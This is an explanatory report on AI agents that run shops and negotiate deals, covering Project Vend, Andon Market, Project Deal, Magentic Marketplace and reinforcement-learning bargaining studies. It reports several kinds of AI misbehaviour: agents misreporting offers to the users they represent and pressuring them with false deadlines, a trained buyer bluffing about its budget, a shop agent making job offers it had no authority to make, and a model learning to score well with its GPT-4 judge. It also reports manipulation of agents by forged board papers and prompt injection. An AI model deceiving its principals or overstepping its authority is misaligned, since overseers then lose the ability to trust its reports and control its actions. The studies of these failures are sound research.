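Anthropic also gave Claudius a chief executive, another agent based on the same underlying model, which it called Seymour Cash. Seymour Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss. It also told Claudius to seek approval for all financial decisions and never to accept a margin below 50%.

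After the supervisor was added, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items fell by half. The supervisor rejected more than a hundred of the shop agent's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many.

Meanwhile, refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A refund can cost a shop much more than a discount. On a $10 item, a 20% discount costs the shop $2, while a full refund costs it $10 if the customer keeps the item. If the number of these discounts fell from 100 to 20, the shop would save $160, but if the number of refunds rose from 10 to 30 over the same period, it would lose $200. Anthropic didn't publish the actual counts, so it isn't clear whether the shop gained or lost overall.

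An approval rate of eight in nine doesn't prove that the supervisor was too lenient, because some customers had probably received the wrong item or nothing, and deserved their money back. Nobody can say how many approvals were mistakes without a person to judge each request. But Anthropic concluded that the supervisor hadn't helped much, and that the business may have become profitable in spite of it.

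The two agents also distracted each other. Employees sometimes found in the morning that the agents had spent the night exchanging increasingly ecstatic messages about "eternal transcendence".

#### Why price checks helped more

One of the most effective changes was the much simpler requirement that the agent look up a new product's price and delivery time before answering a customer who asked for it. In phase one, it had tended to reply immediately with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. The new procedure led to higher prices and longer waits, but they were realistic.

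A price check works because it gives the agent information from outside the conversation. If a supplier charges $60 for a cube, nothing the customer says changes that figure. The check also helps because it comes before the agent has made a promise that would be awkward to break.

A supervisor built on the same model as the shop agent adds much less protection than an independent one. If the shop agent wrongly gives in to 30% of unreasonable requests, an independent supervisor with the same failure rate would approve 30% of those, so only 9% of all unreasonable requests would succeed. But if both agents run on the same model and read the same emotional appeal, whatever persuaded the first will probably persuade the second. In the extreme case, the supervisor approves every request the shop agent wrongly accepted, and 30% still succeed. Anthropic similarly notes that its supervisor shared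 many of the shop agent's blind spots.

The supervisor may also have received only the shop agent's account of events. An agent that has already decided to be generous is likely to present the customer's case favorably.

The procedure would have prevented the sale of cubes below cost, but it would not stop an agent that knows the cost from being too generous with discounts. A program could block any sale below cost. A third agent, which designed T-shirts and other branded goods, was more useful than the supervisor. Anthropic thinks this was partly because its job was clearly separate, which let the shop agent concentrate on food and drinks.

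#### How much the improvement proves

Project Vend can't show which change made the shop profitable. Between the two phases, Anthropic replaced the model, rewrote the prompts and added tools, and it kept adjusting the setup during phase two. A fair test would run Sonnet 3.7 with the new tools, or Sonnet 4.5 with the old ones.

The customers' behavior also changed. Many employees treated the shop as a game and tried to trick the agent from the start. By the later months they had begun to tire of asking for discounts, so the agent may have granted fewer partly because fewer people asked. To measure its firmness, researchers would need to compare the proportion of requests it refused in each phase, using requests of similar difficulty.

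There was no human shopkeeper for comparison either. A person might also have struggled to make money selling drinks next to a fridge of free ones, but seems very unlikely to have repeatedly sold tungsten below cost. Colleagues who enjoy tricking a chatbot would probably not try the same things on a person whose job was at stake.

After phase two, Anthropic still suspected that many of the problems arose because training for helpfulness led the models to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. The discounts and the free cubes would fit this explanation. But the project didn't compare models with different training, and poor memory, missing cost data and misjudgement explain several of the failures at least as well.

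### False claims and forged papers

The phase-two agents were still bad at checking what people told them. In a vote to name the new supervisor, one employee said their whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", a name suggested by a colleague called Mihir. The agent accepted this without evidence. When someone then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", the agent announced that Mihir himself was now the chief executive, and the people running the project had to step in.

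The agents were also easy to interest in bad contracts. An engineer proposed locking in a price for a large quantity of onions to buy in January, and the supervisor enthusiastically offered 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. If the market price was higher in January, the shop would pay the difference, so a rise to 80 cents would have cost it $60. The supervisor cancelled the deal after another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans futures contracts on onions.

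On another occasion, an employee reported thefts from the fridge, and the shop agent offered the employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour. The wage was below California's minimum, and the agent had no authority to make the offer.

Anthropic's staff were by then losing interest in such tricks, so the company gave the machine to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who tested both the old and the new setup. The agent started with $1,000. Futurism reports that it bought a PlayStation 5, wine and live fish, among other things.

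In the newer setup, which had a supervisor, the reporters produced forged board papers that purported to suspend the supervisor's authority and stop all selling for profit. Both agents eventually accepted the papers as genuine, and prices went to zero.

A second agent was supposed to protect the shop from this kind of manipulation, but here it gave the reporters another agent to manipulate. The agents needed an independent way to contact the board, or a rule that no message from a customer could change who was in charge. Thinking harder about the document would not have shown whether it was genuine, since a good forgery looks like the real thing.

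Accounts of the loss differ. The *Journal*'s headline put it at hundreds of dollars, while its article described the business as more than $1,000 in the red. These figures may not measure the same thing, since a shop that starts with $1,000 and ends $1,000 in debt has lost $2,000. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports only that the machine went bankrupt after reporters manipulated the agent into giving away all its stock.

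The reporters had a strong incentive to push the agent as far as they could, because its failure would make a better story. Their success rate is therefore a poor guide to how often ordinary customers would get free goods. Their success does show that a few determined people without special access could defeat the improved setup. A shop open to the public would have to withstand equally determined people who have more to gain than a story.

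### A store in San Francisco

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a real shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco's Cow Hollow neighbourhood. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the owners gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. According to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, which summarises Andon Labs' announcement, Luna was free to decide how to use the space. It chose the concept, stock and prices, hired staff, and commissioned an artist to paint the shop's logo on a wall.

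The agent has more freedom than Claudius had, but it doesn't work alone. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, says that the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, most without human input. It consults a human board about broken tools, missing abilities and uncertain strategy. Fortune (2026) reports that the two full-time employees legally work for Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. With this support, the agent can make serious mistakes without the consequences they would have for an ordinary shop or its staff.

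Luna's early mistakes were mostly organisational. It had trouble with employees' schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. It also predicted that the shop would be profitable within three months, which its founders thought unlikely. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes the shop as looking like any other boutique with mediocre home decor.

*That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the agent decided in August to fire an employee. An agent disposed only to please people would probably not have done this. But firing someone based on a staff record is very different from refusing a customer who is pleading for a discount, and one decision is weak evidence of a general disposition. Barmann also considers the shop mainly a marketing tool for Andon Labs. Whether or not that is fair, the company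 benefits from publicity about both the agent's successes and its blunders.

By September, about five months after the opening, a visitor from the news site SFGate found no customers and a shop losing money quickly. Luna's three-month forecast had been badly wrong. This doesn't show that the agent negotiates badly, because new shops often lose money at first, and the rent or the choice of products could explain the loss even if Luna got excellent prices from its suppliers.

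Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona orders the supplies. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) collected some of its mistakes. In its first week of ordering, Mona bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff explained that they couldn't cook them, it suggested using a high-speed oven, but they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so it ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed its strangest purchases to customers on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame.

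## Markets in which agents trade for people

A shop agent's losses appear in the shop's own accounts, but a person whose agent makes a bad deal loses money and may never learn that a different agent would have got a better price. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real people and real goods.

### Project Deal

In December 2025, 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office let Claude models trade their belongings for a week. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for each person's agent and gave everyone a $100 budget.

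The agents traded in a Slack channel that gave them turns at random. On its turn, an agent could list an item, make an offer for someone else's item or close a deal. It had to do all this in ordinary language and could not consult the person it represented.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market with the same people. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants didn't know how the copies differed or which one's trades would be carried out. They answered a survey about all four results before learning that it was one of the all-Opus markets, and then they met to exchange the goods.

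In the real market, the agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, worth just over $4,000 in total. Not every purchase was useful. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

### Opus against Haiku

Several things changed at once in Project Vend, but Project Deal assigned Haiku and Opus to people at random. People with nicer things to sell or clearer instructions were no more likely to get Opus, so a consistent difference between the two groups suggests that the model caused it.

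Running the market several times helped too. A bicycle normally costs more than a bag of ping-pong balls whoever sells it, and this variation can hide a difference of a few dollars between agents. But 161 items sold in at least two of the four markets, so Anthropic could compare prices for the same item. These are its estimates of Opus's advantage over Haiku:

| Outcome | With Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
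| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The price differences are small in dollars, but each is more than a fifth of the median price of $12.

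One of the largest price gaps was for a broken folding bike. The seller's agent sold the bike to the same buyer for $65 when the agent ran on Opus and for $38 when it ran on Haiku. The $27 difference is ten times the average advantage that Opus gave sellers.

Opus didn't bargain especially cleverly over the bike. In an all-Opus market, the buyer's agent said it could spend up to $100. The seller's agent asked for about $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they split the difference at $65. GPT-4 also tended to meet in the middle in early tournaments. A lab-grown ruby shows another way Opus could do better. Opus asked $60 for it and several interested buyers pushed the price up to $65, while Haiku asked $40 and came down to $35.

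The price estimates are less reliable than the estimates of the number of deals. Each person was randomly assigned a model, but the agents chose whom to trade with. If Opus was better at finding keen buyers, some of the $2.68 comes from that rather than from better haggling. Anthropic acknowledges that this could overstate the effect on prices. The distinction matters little to sellers, but it matters to anyone using these figures to measure bargaining.

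The two extra deals are also an advantage over other people in the same market. If an Opus agent buys a lamp before a Haiku agent can, one person gains a deal that the other loses, so giving everyone Opus might not give everyone two more deals.

### Losses that people did not notice

Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 meaning fair to both. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku agents 4.06. The average can be near 4 even if some deals are unfair, because deals that are unfair to the buyer cancel out deals that are unfair to the seller. But people were also about equally satisfied with deals from either model. Satisfaction was 0.2 points higher for Opus on a seven-point scale, a difference that could easily be chance.

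Participants also ranked their results from the four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher.

Twenty-eight people are too few to show that the model made no difference to them. At least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the share who prefer Opus runs from about 41% to 78%, so people could have anything from a slight preference for Haiku to a strong one for Opus.

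The 11 people may not have been wrong, either. In the real market, the average participant made about 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases. By Anthropic's estimates, using Haiku for all of them would cost about $14 (2.7 × $2.68 + 2.7 × $2.45), not counting missed deals. Someone whose Haiku agent found the one thing they really wanted could reasonably prefer that to saving $14.

Participants also had a better chance of noticing a loss than most customers would, since they saw four results side by side. Someone with a single agent sees only one price, so if the agent sells their bike for $38, they don't learn that another agent would have got $65.

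### Instructions to bargain hard

Some participants wanted a friendly agent because they would be trading with colleagues. Others wanted a tough agent, and one told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify the people who had asked for aggressive bargaining.

Items sold by aggressive sellers fetched about $6 more than other people's. But these sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After accounting for that, Anthropic found an advantage of only about $1, which was not significant. Aggressive buyers paid slightly more than other buyers, but this difference wasn't significant either.

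Anthropic concludes that the choice of model mattered much more than the instructions, but the data are too limited to establish this. The published estimates and p-values imply the following rough 95% ranges:

| Outcome | Estimated effect of aggressive instructions | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of selling an item | +5.2 percentage points | −8 to +18 |
| Selling price, given the asking price | +$0.95 | −$0.80 to +$2.70 |
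| Buying price | +$0.56 | −$3.30 to +$4.50 |

Aggressive instructions could have earned sellers up to $2.70 more per item or saved buyers up to $3.30. Both amounts are at least as large as the estimated advantage of having Opus. The data are also consistent with such instructions doing harm.

People also chose their own instructions rather than being assigned them at random, so those who asked for a tough agent may have owned different things or valued them differently.

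Adjusting for asking prices also has a drawback. Opening high is one of the main ways to bargain hard, and opening prices strongly predicted final prices in the model tournaments. People who wanted a tough negotiation may have named higher asking prices for that reason, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect it is supposed to measure. The adjustment is right if they instead had more valuable things to sell, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

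The agents followed instructions about style. One participant asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and his agent wiped away tears and tipped its hat while haggling over the bike. But an instruction to "negotiate hard" gives an agent a goal but no method, and it doesn't teach the agent to recognize when a buyer is about to walk away.

More detailed instructions seem to matter a lot. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had people write strategies for agents that bargained over a used Toyota. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so every pair had the same bargaining zone. People earned a bonus based on their agents' surplus and could test their instructions as often as they liked before submitting them.

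A numerical summary of the instructions' text explained 63% of the variation in results, while using better models made little difference. Anthropic found nearly the opposite. Vaccaro and colleagues found that instructions also mattered in the MIT competition, where agents with dominant prompts got more out of the deals they closed.

The difference in instructions could explain much of the conflict. A strategy that people have written for a known car and tested repeatedly can specify an opening price, the size of each concession and when to leave, which gives the model some of the skill it lacks. A remark in a short interview about many unrelated items mostly tells the model what attitude to take. The MIT competition also had far more negotiations, so it could detect effects that Project Deal would miss.

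### Magentic Marketplace

Project Deal took place among colleagues, with no businesses trying to exploit the agents. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studied a more commercial setting, though without real people or goods. In Microsoft's simulation, agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 restaurants or building contractors.

Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent had to search for suitable businesses, ask them questions, receive proposals and pay for one. A purchase was worth twice the items' average price if it met every requirement, and nothing otherwise. If a meal costs $20 on average and the agent pays $18 for it at a suitable restaurant, the customer gains $22. If the customer wanted outdoor seating and the restaurant has none, the customer loses the $18.

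Some models came close to the best possible result when the researchers gave them the three most suitable businesses. They did worse when they had to search for businesses themselves. As the list of search results grew from 3 businesses to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses on the longer lists. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted far more, but it also did worse as the lists grew.

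#### Taking the first offer

Agents overwhelmingly accepted the first proposal they received. Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a blog post about the experiments, gives these figures:

| Model | Chose first proposal | Chose second | Chose third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
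| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

GPT-4.1 was the least extreme. Among contractors, it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13%.

All these percentages are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each comes from only about 15 purchases. The preference for the first offer is too strong to be chance, but the differences between models could be due to chance.

Bansal and colleagues call this behaviour anchoring. It differs from the anchoring in the model tournaments because here the agents stop looking for other offers. If one restaurant offers a meal for $18 immediately and another would offer it for $15 a few seconds later, an agent that pays at once never sees the cheaper offer. Businesses then gain more from answering quickly than from lowering their prices.

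When all the offers are equally good, an agent loses nothing by taking the first one. To measure how much agents lose by habitually taking the first offer, researchers would have to make the later offers better by a known amount and see how large the difference must be before agents wait for them.

#### Manipulation

In another experiment, some businesses described themselves dishonestly, claiming awards they hadn't won, inventing happy customers, spreading fear about their competitors or using prompt injection.

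- Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost completely unaffected.
- GPT-4.1 also resisted most attempts.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash ignored most of them, but the strongest prompt injection cut honest restaurants' average payments to 1.6 out of a possible 3.
- GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B sent every payment to the dishonest business under prompt injection.
- The last two also paid dishonest businesses more because of fake awards and invented customers.

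Resisting manipulation is evidently a different skill from comparing offers. Sonnet 4.5 was the hardest model to deceive, yet it took the first offer 93% of the time, so a dishonest business could have done better against it by replying first than by lying.

### Newer models and closer supervision

Microsoft later tested newer models in its *SocialReasoning-Bench*, where an agent buys a product for a user from a seller agent that always runs on Gemini 3 Flash. The buyer agents ran on GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Nearly every negotiation ended in a deal, but all four models got a share of the surplus at or near zero. Telling them explicitly to work for the best possible outcome raised GPT-5.4's share by 0.12 and barely helped GPT-4.1.

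Microsoft also compared each agent's actions with those of a simple program that gathers information, opens with a favourable offer and concedes only when it has to. GPT-4.1 did badly on process and outcome in 95% of the purchases. The three newer models mostly followed a sensible process but still got a poor deal in about 90% of purchases. These results are better evidence than Project Deal's that effort can't replace ability, because the researchers controlled the instructions and could see that the agents were trying.

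The near-zero shares in Microsoft's test are partly due to its design, however. The seller always opened above the buyer's reservation price, so a buyer could negotiate a large discount and still keep little of the surplus. Suppose the buyer's limit is 100 and the seller's is 60. If the seller opens at 130 and the buyer bargains down to 98, the buyer has cut the price by 32 but gets only 5% of the surplus. By contrast, in the tournament by Bergemann and colleagues, GPT-4.1 kept about a third of the surplus in the deals it closed as a buyer.

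#### When people can step in

In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people in groups of three traded coloured chips that each of them valued differently. They could choose to use an AI advisor that suggested moves in one game, a coach that commented on their own plans in another, and a delegate that acted for them without asking for approval in a third. All three assistants ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

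In an earlier experiment, groups without AI had achieved 54% of the largest possible surplus. Access to the delegate was associated with an extra 8 percentage points, compared with less than 1 for the advisor and about 3 for the coach. The delegate's result was no longer significant after correcting for three comparisons. Only 19% of participants wanted the delegate for future games, while 44% wanted the advisor, and many liked having the final say.

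The researchers think the advisor helped less because people ignored its suggestions or changed them into more cautious trades. Time pressure may also have contributed, since the AI took about 10 seconds to respond and people had only 60 seconds per turn to read the advice and act on it.

People are lukewarm about letting agents negotiate for them. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) reports a November experiment in which 1,688 participants rated their willingness to delegate future negotiations at an average of 4.1 on a six-point scale.

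Users may benefit more from staying in touch with an agent than from taking over its decisions. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. When one side's agent could consult a user and needed that user's approval for the deal, that side earned 13.7% more on average. The gain was largest when the agents bargained over a single price or a sum of money, and was not significant in two games about dividing several kinds of goods.

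The gain came from the content of the user's messages. It disappeared when the user sent only neutral replies such as "I'll leave it to you", and about half of it remained when a substantive conversation at the start was followed by neutral replies. This fits the finding by Imas and colleagues that detailed guidance matters. But GPT-5.6 Terra simulated the users, so the side with a user had help from a second capable model. A real person might give worse advice or lose patience.

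In 14.3% of games, agents misled or improperly pressured the user they represented. One agent reported that the counterpart was offering $52 when the offer was $48. Another said it would finalise the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit. The users never saw the messages between the two agents, so they could not check what their agent told them.

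## Experiments that change the training or the interface

Agents in tournaments, shops and markets have often conceded too much, but observing them can't show why. To find the cause, researchers have to change a model's training or its surroundings and check whether it then bargains differently. There are four main explanations for soft bargaining:

- Training as an assistant makes models eager to please whoever they are talking to.
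- Training mostly rewarded single replies, so models did not learn to plan over many turns.
- The chat format invites accommodation, because the counterpart's messages appear where a user's requests normally would.
- The instructions left the goal unclear.

If unclear goals are the problem, an explicit rule should fix it. If the chat format is the problem, the same model should bargain harder when the conversation takes another form. The results of retraining are harder to interpret, because practice at bargaining would help both a model that assistant training had made too soft and one that had never learned to plan ahead. Practice can also make up for vague instructions, since the model learns from the reward what counts.

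### Training a buyer on prices

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a Qwen model to act as a buyer. The model has 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while the models it was compared with have up to a trillion. The buyer practised on 802 products from Amazon listings and was tested on another 128. The seller was a copy of the same model without this training. A program blocked any seller message that went below the seller's minimum price, so the buyer couldn't earn rewards from such mistakes.

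For a buyer's maximum *b*, a seller's minimum *s* and a price *p*, a deal earned the buyer:

reward = (*b* − *p*) / |*b* − *s*|, limited to between −1 and 1

When a bargaining zone existed, the reward was the buyer's share of the surplus. When the zone was empty, any price the seller could accept was high enough to make the reward −1. Ending without a deal earned 0. The buyer also got −1 if it offered more than its maximum or broke the required message format. Nobody rated how pleasant or helpful the buyer was.

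The model negotiated over each product several times. The training algorithm compared each attempt with the others and made the choices in the better ones more likely. Over 60 rounds of training, the buyer's behaviour went through four stages:

1. Up to round 12, it learned to open lower. Before training, it had opened close to its maximum.
2. From round 12 to round 20, it opened so low that sellers kept refusing. Negotiations dragged on and the deal rate fell to its lowest point.
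3. From round 20 to round 30, it raised its opening offers slightly and closed more deals.
4. From round 30 on, it lowered its opening offers again, but this time the deal rate stayed at about 90%.

One test product had a list price of $70, and the buyer could pay at most $56. The untrained model opened at $50. When the seller asked for $60, it raised its offer straight to $56 and kept none of the surplus. The trained model opened at $10, went up to $25 and then $30, and bought the product at that price.

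Liu and colleagues credit the last stage to skill in persuasion. Negotiations did get longer, which fits that explanation, but persistence would have the same effect on a seller that gives in easily. The researchers didn't test whether the same offers would have worked with blander messages. Some of the persuasion was dishonest. At $30, the buyer said it could go no higher, although it had another $26 to spend. The reward depended on the price and the rules of the game, so it didn't discourage such bluffs.

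#### Comparison with larger models

On the 128 test products, the trained buyer did far better than much larger models:

| Buyer | Parameters | Reward | Deal rate | Surplus share per deal | Offers above its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 30 billion | 0.77 | 92% | 84% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | not public | 0.40 | 92% | 44% | 0% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 1 trillion | 0.34 | 91% | 37% | 0.2% |
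| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 671 billion | 0.32 | 92% | 33% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 0.11 | 79% | 17% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 30 billion | 0.01 | 73% | 24% | 10.4% |

A model of this size can therefore bargain well, so its earlier failures did not come from a lack of capacity. But unlike the other models, the trained buyer had practised against this seller. The trained buyer's reward fell to 0.41 when GPT-5.4 was the seller, so roughly half of its original score may reflect a weak or familiar opponent. Its reward was still more than twice the 0.18 that GPT-5.4 received as a buyer, although it closed only 75% of its deals and GPT-5.4 closed 91%.

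#### Hostile sellers

The researchers also told the seller to beg, to insult the buyer, or to refuse nearly every offer. The buyers' average rewards were:

| Buyer | Neutral seller | Begging | Insulting | Unyielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.07 | −0.07 |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 0.01 | −0.02 | −0.16 | −0.37 |

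Liu and colleagues attribute the untrained models' low scores against the begging seller to artificial empathy. The scores are weak evidence for this, because these models did almost as badly against a neutral seller. Begging lowered GPT-5.4's score by only 0.02 points, while insults lowered it by 0.28. Pleading had worked better on GPT-4 in NegotiationArena, though in different games.

Insults could work by making a buyer try to restore good relations. But a seller told to be aggressive may also ask for more and concede less, which would leave the buyer worse off even if it ignored the tone.

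### A seller with several buyers

Liu, Chen and colleagues trained the same Qwen model as a seller in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (July 2026). The model negotiated with three buyers in separate conversations and could send only seven messages in total. One buyer could pay at least the list price, while the other two had smaller budgets. All three opened at 25% to 30% of the list price, so the seller could learn little from their first offers about who could pay most.

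The seller first learned to stop offering prices below its cost, which it had been doing in about a quarter of negotiations. It then closed more deals, but at prices barely above cost. It began to get much better prices and to find the richest buyer reliably only after round 30.

On test products, the trained seller earned a reward of 0.58, compared with 0.12 for GPT-5.1 on its high reasoning setting. A reward of 1 meant selling at the list price or above, and 0 meant no deal or a sale at cost. The trained seller sold to the richest buyer in 99.5% of its deals. GPT-5.1 contacted nearly every buyer but sold to the richest in only 38% of its deals, close to the 33% expected from choosing at random.

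Liu and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback made these models too agreeable, but they didn't test this by comparing models with different feedback training. Choosing the wrong buyer also isn't an obvious sign of eagerness to please, since GPT-5.1 could have been just as friendly to the buyer with the most money and earned more.

The study offers better evidence about unclear goals. The instructions explicitly forbade selling at a loss, yet 11 of the 12 models without this training sometimes offered or accepted a price below cost. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 36% of negotiations, DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 3% to 4%, and GPT-5.1 with high reasoning never did.

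A second test used five buyers with random budgets who could choose their own opening offers. The trained seller earned 0.54 and GPT-5.1 earned 0.40. In 64% of these negotiations, the richest buyer made the highest opening offer, which made that buyer much easier to find. Much of the trained seller's original lead therefore came from a market designed to hide who could pay most. The buyers in both tests also came from a single training run, so even the second test is weak evidence of how the seller would do with people.

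### Imitation followed by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning doesn't always make an agent bargain harder. In addition to their tournament, Bergemann and colleagues trained two smaller Qwen models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, in two stages. First they had DeepSeek-R1 negotiate with itself and trained the Qwen models to imitate it. Then they applied reinforcement learning, with GPT-4.1 as the opponent. After each stage they tested the models against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, which the models had not met in training. These are some of the results:

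| Measure | Opponent | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus share per deal, 8B buyer | GPT-4.1 | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| Surplus share per deal, 8B buyer | o3-mini | 11.2% | 36.1% | 11.6% |
| Deal rate, 14B seller | GPT-4.1 | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| Deal rate, 14B seller | o3-mini | 94.5% | 41.0% | 95.5% |
| Limit violations with no bargaining zone, 8B seller | GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |
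| Limit violations with no bargaining zone, 8B seller | o3-mini | 4.0% | 0.25% | 6.5% |

Imitation roughly doubled the surplus share in most cases but usually reduced the number of deals. Reinforcement learning then reversed both changes. The exception was the 8B buyer, initially the weakest negotiator, whose deal rate against GPT-4.1 rose from 54% to 70% with imitation. It may have had to learn how to negotiate at all before it could become selective.

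Imitation also taught the models to adjust to the value of the product. For the cheapest fifth of products, the 8B buyer kept 1.8% of the surplus against o3-mini before imitation and 31.5% after it.

#### What the reward explains

Bergemann and colleagues attribute the reversal to the reward. An agent could earn up to 1.5 points for valid commands and consistent offers, plus its share of the surplus if it closed a deal. A deal beyond the agent's limit earned no surplus share, and neither did walking away. If a seller needs 100 and the buyer can pay at most 60, accepting 60 therefore scores no worse than leaving. Because only closing a deal can earn a surplus share, training pushes the agent towards closing.

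This is a good explanation for the limit violations. The April buyer would have received −1 for such a deal, and it almost completely stopped making offers beyond its limit. The contrast fits the explanation, although the two studies differ in too many other ways to be a controlled comparison.

The reward explains the loss of surplus less well. For the 14B seller, closing more deals was the right thing to learn because it raised the seller's overall share of the surplus, counting failed negotiations as zero. After imitation, sellers kept at most 68% of the surplus per deal at any price level, so with a deal rate of 49.3%, their overall share was no more than 34%. After reinforcement learning, the 14B seller's overall share was about 40% (99.0% × 40.2%). The untrained seller averaged 38%, so the imitation-trained seller earned less than the untrained one despite bargaining harder.

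By contrast, reinforcement learning made the 8B buyer worse at earning the surplus that the reward was supposed to encourage. After imitation, its overall share against GPT-4.1 was about 28% (69.8% × 40.8%). After reinforcement learning, it kept 20.4% per deal, so it would have earned less overall even if it had closed every deal. A tendency to close therefore can't fully explain its results. The points for valid commands and consistency may have outweighed the surplus in the reward, or the training may have worked badly for such a small model.

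### Training for social goals

A program can calculate the reward in a price negotiation, but a judge has to score how well a model achieves a private goal, such as getting a friend to share a blanket. A model trained on those scores can learn to raise them without getting better at the task.

In *SOTOPIA-π*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write new Sotopia tasks and play out conversations, then trained the small model Mistral-7B to imitate the ones that GPT-4 had rated highly for achieving the goal. Next, Mistral played both characters itself, and the researchers trained it further on its own best-rated conversations. On the full set of Sotopia tasks, its goal score rose from 5.07 to 7.62 out of 10, equal to GPT-4's.

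GPT-4 was also the judge in that test. On the hard tasks, the researchers asked people to rate the conversations as well:

| Agent | Goal score from GPT-4 | Goal score from people |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B after both stages | 5.71 | 4.29 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 |

As the judge, GPT-4 rated the GPT-4 agent and the trained Mistral agent almost equally, while people rated Mistral nearly a full point lower. The judge overrated the GPT-4 agent by 0.64 points and Mistral by 1.42, and its overrating of Mistral grew during training. Mistral also improved in human ratings, but part of its apparent progress came from learning to score well with GPT-4.

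#### Single replies or whole conversations

Later methods used reinforcement learning. Sotopia-RL (2025) scores each reply and trains on it separately. Wang, Wang and colleagues argue that this produces short-sighted agents, so their method, SocialRL, trains on whole conversations. After every reply, a model writes two to four yes-or-no criteria for each of six qualities, including progress towards the goal, attention to the relationship and staying in character. A reply that meets three of four criteria for progress scores 0.75 on that quality. Building rapport counts for more early in the conversation, and progress towards the goal counts for more in the middle. The last reply also earns a reward for the final result.

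They compared several methods on the same model, Qwen2.5-7B. The goal figures are the share of conversations in which it achieved its goal, averaged over four partners, and the relationship scale runs from −1 to 1:

| Training | What it rewards or copies | Goals achieved | Change in relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 42.3% | 0.31 |
| Imitation | Expert conversations | 47.4% | 0.29 |
| Sotopia-RL | Each reply separately | 48.6% | 0.26 |
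| ArCHer | Whole conversations, final result only | 41.6% | 0.29 |
| SocialRL | Whole conversations, every reply and final result | 52.3% | 0.36 |

ArCHer trains on whole conversations, but it did no better than the untrained model and did not outperform Sotopia-RL, which trains on single replies. This suggests that training on single replies is not the main problem. Training on whole conversations seems to help only when the agent also gets feedback during the conversation. When Wang, Wang and colleagues removed parts of their method, removing the scores for individual replies hurt performance most. Still, Sotopia-RL's gains came with a worse relationship score, which fits the complaint that it ignores the longer-term effects of a reply.

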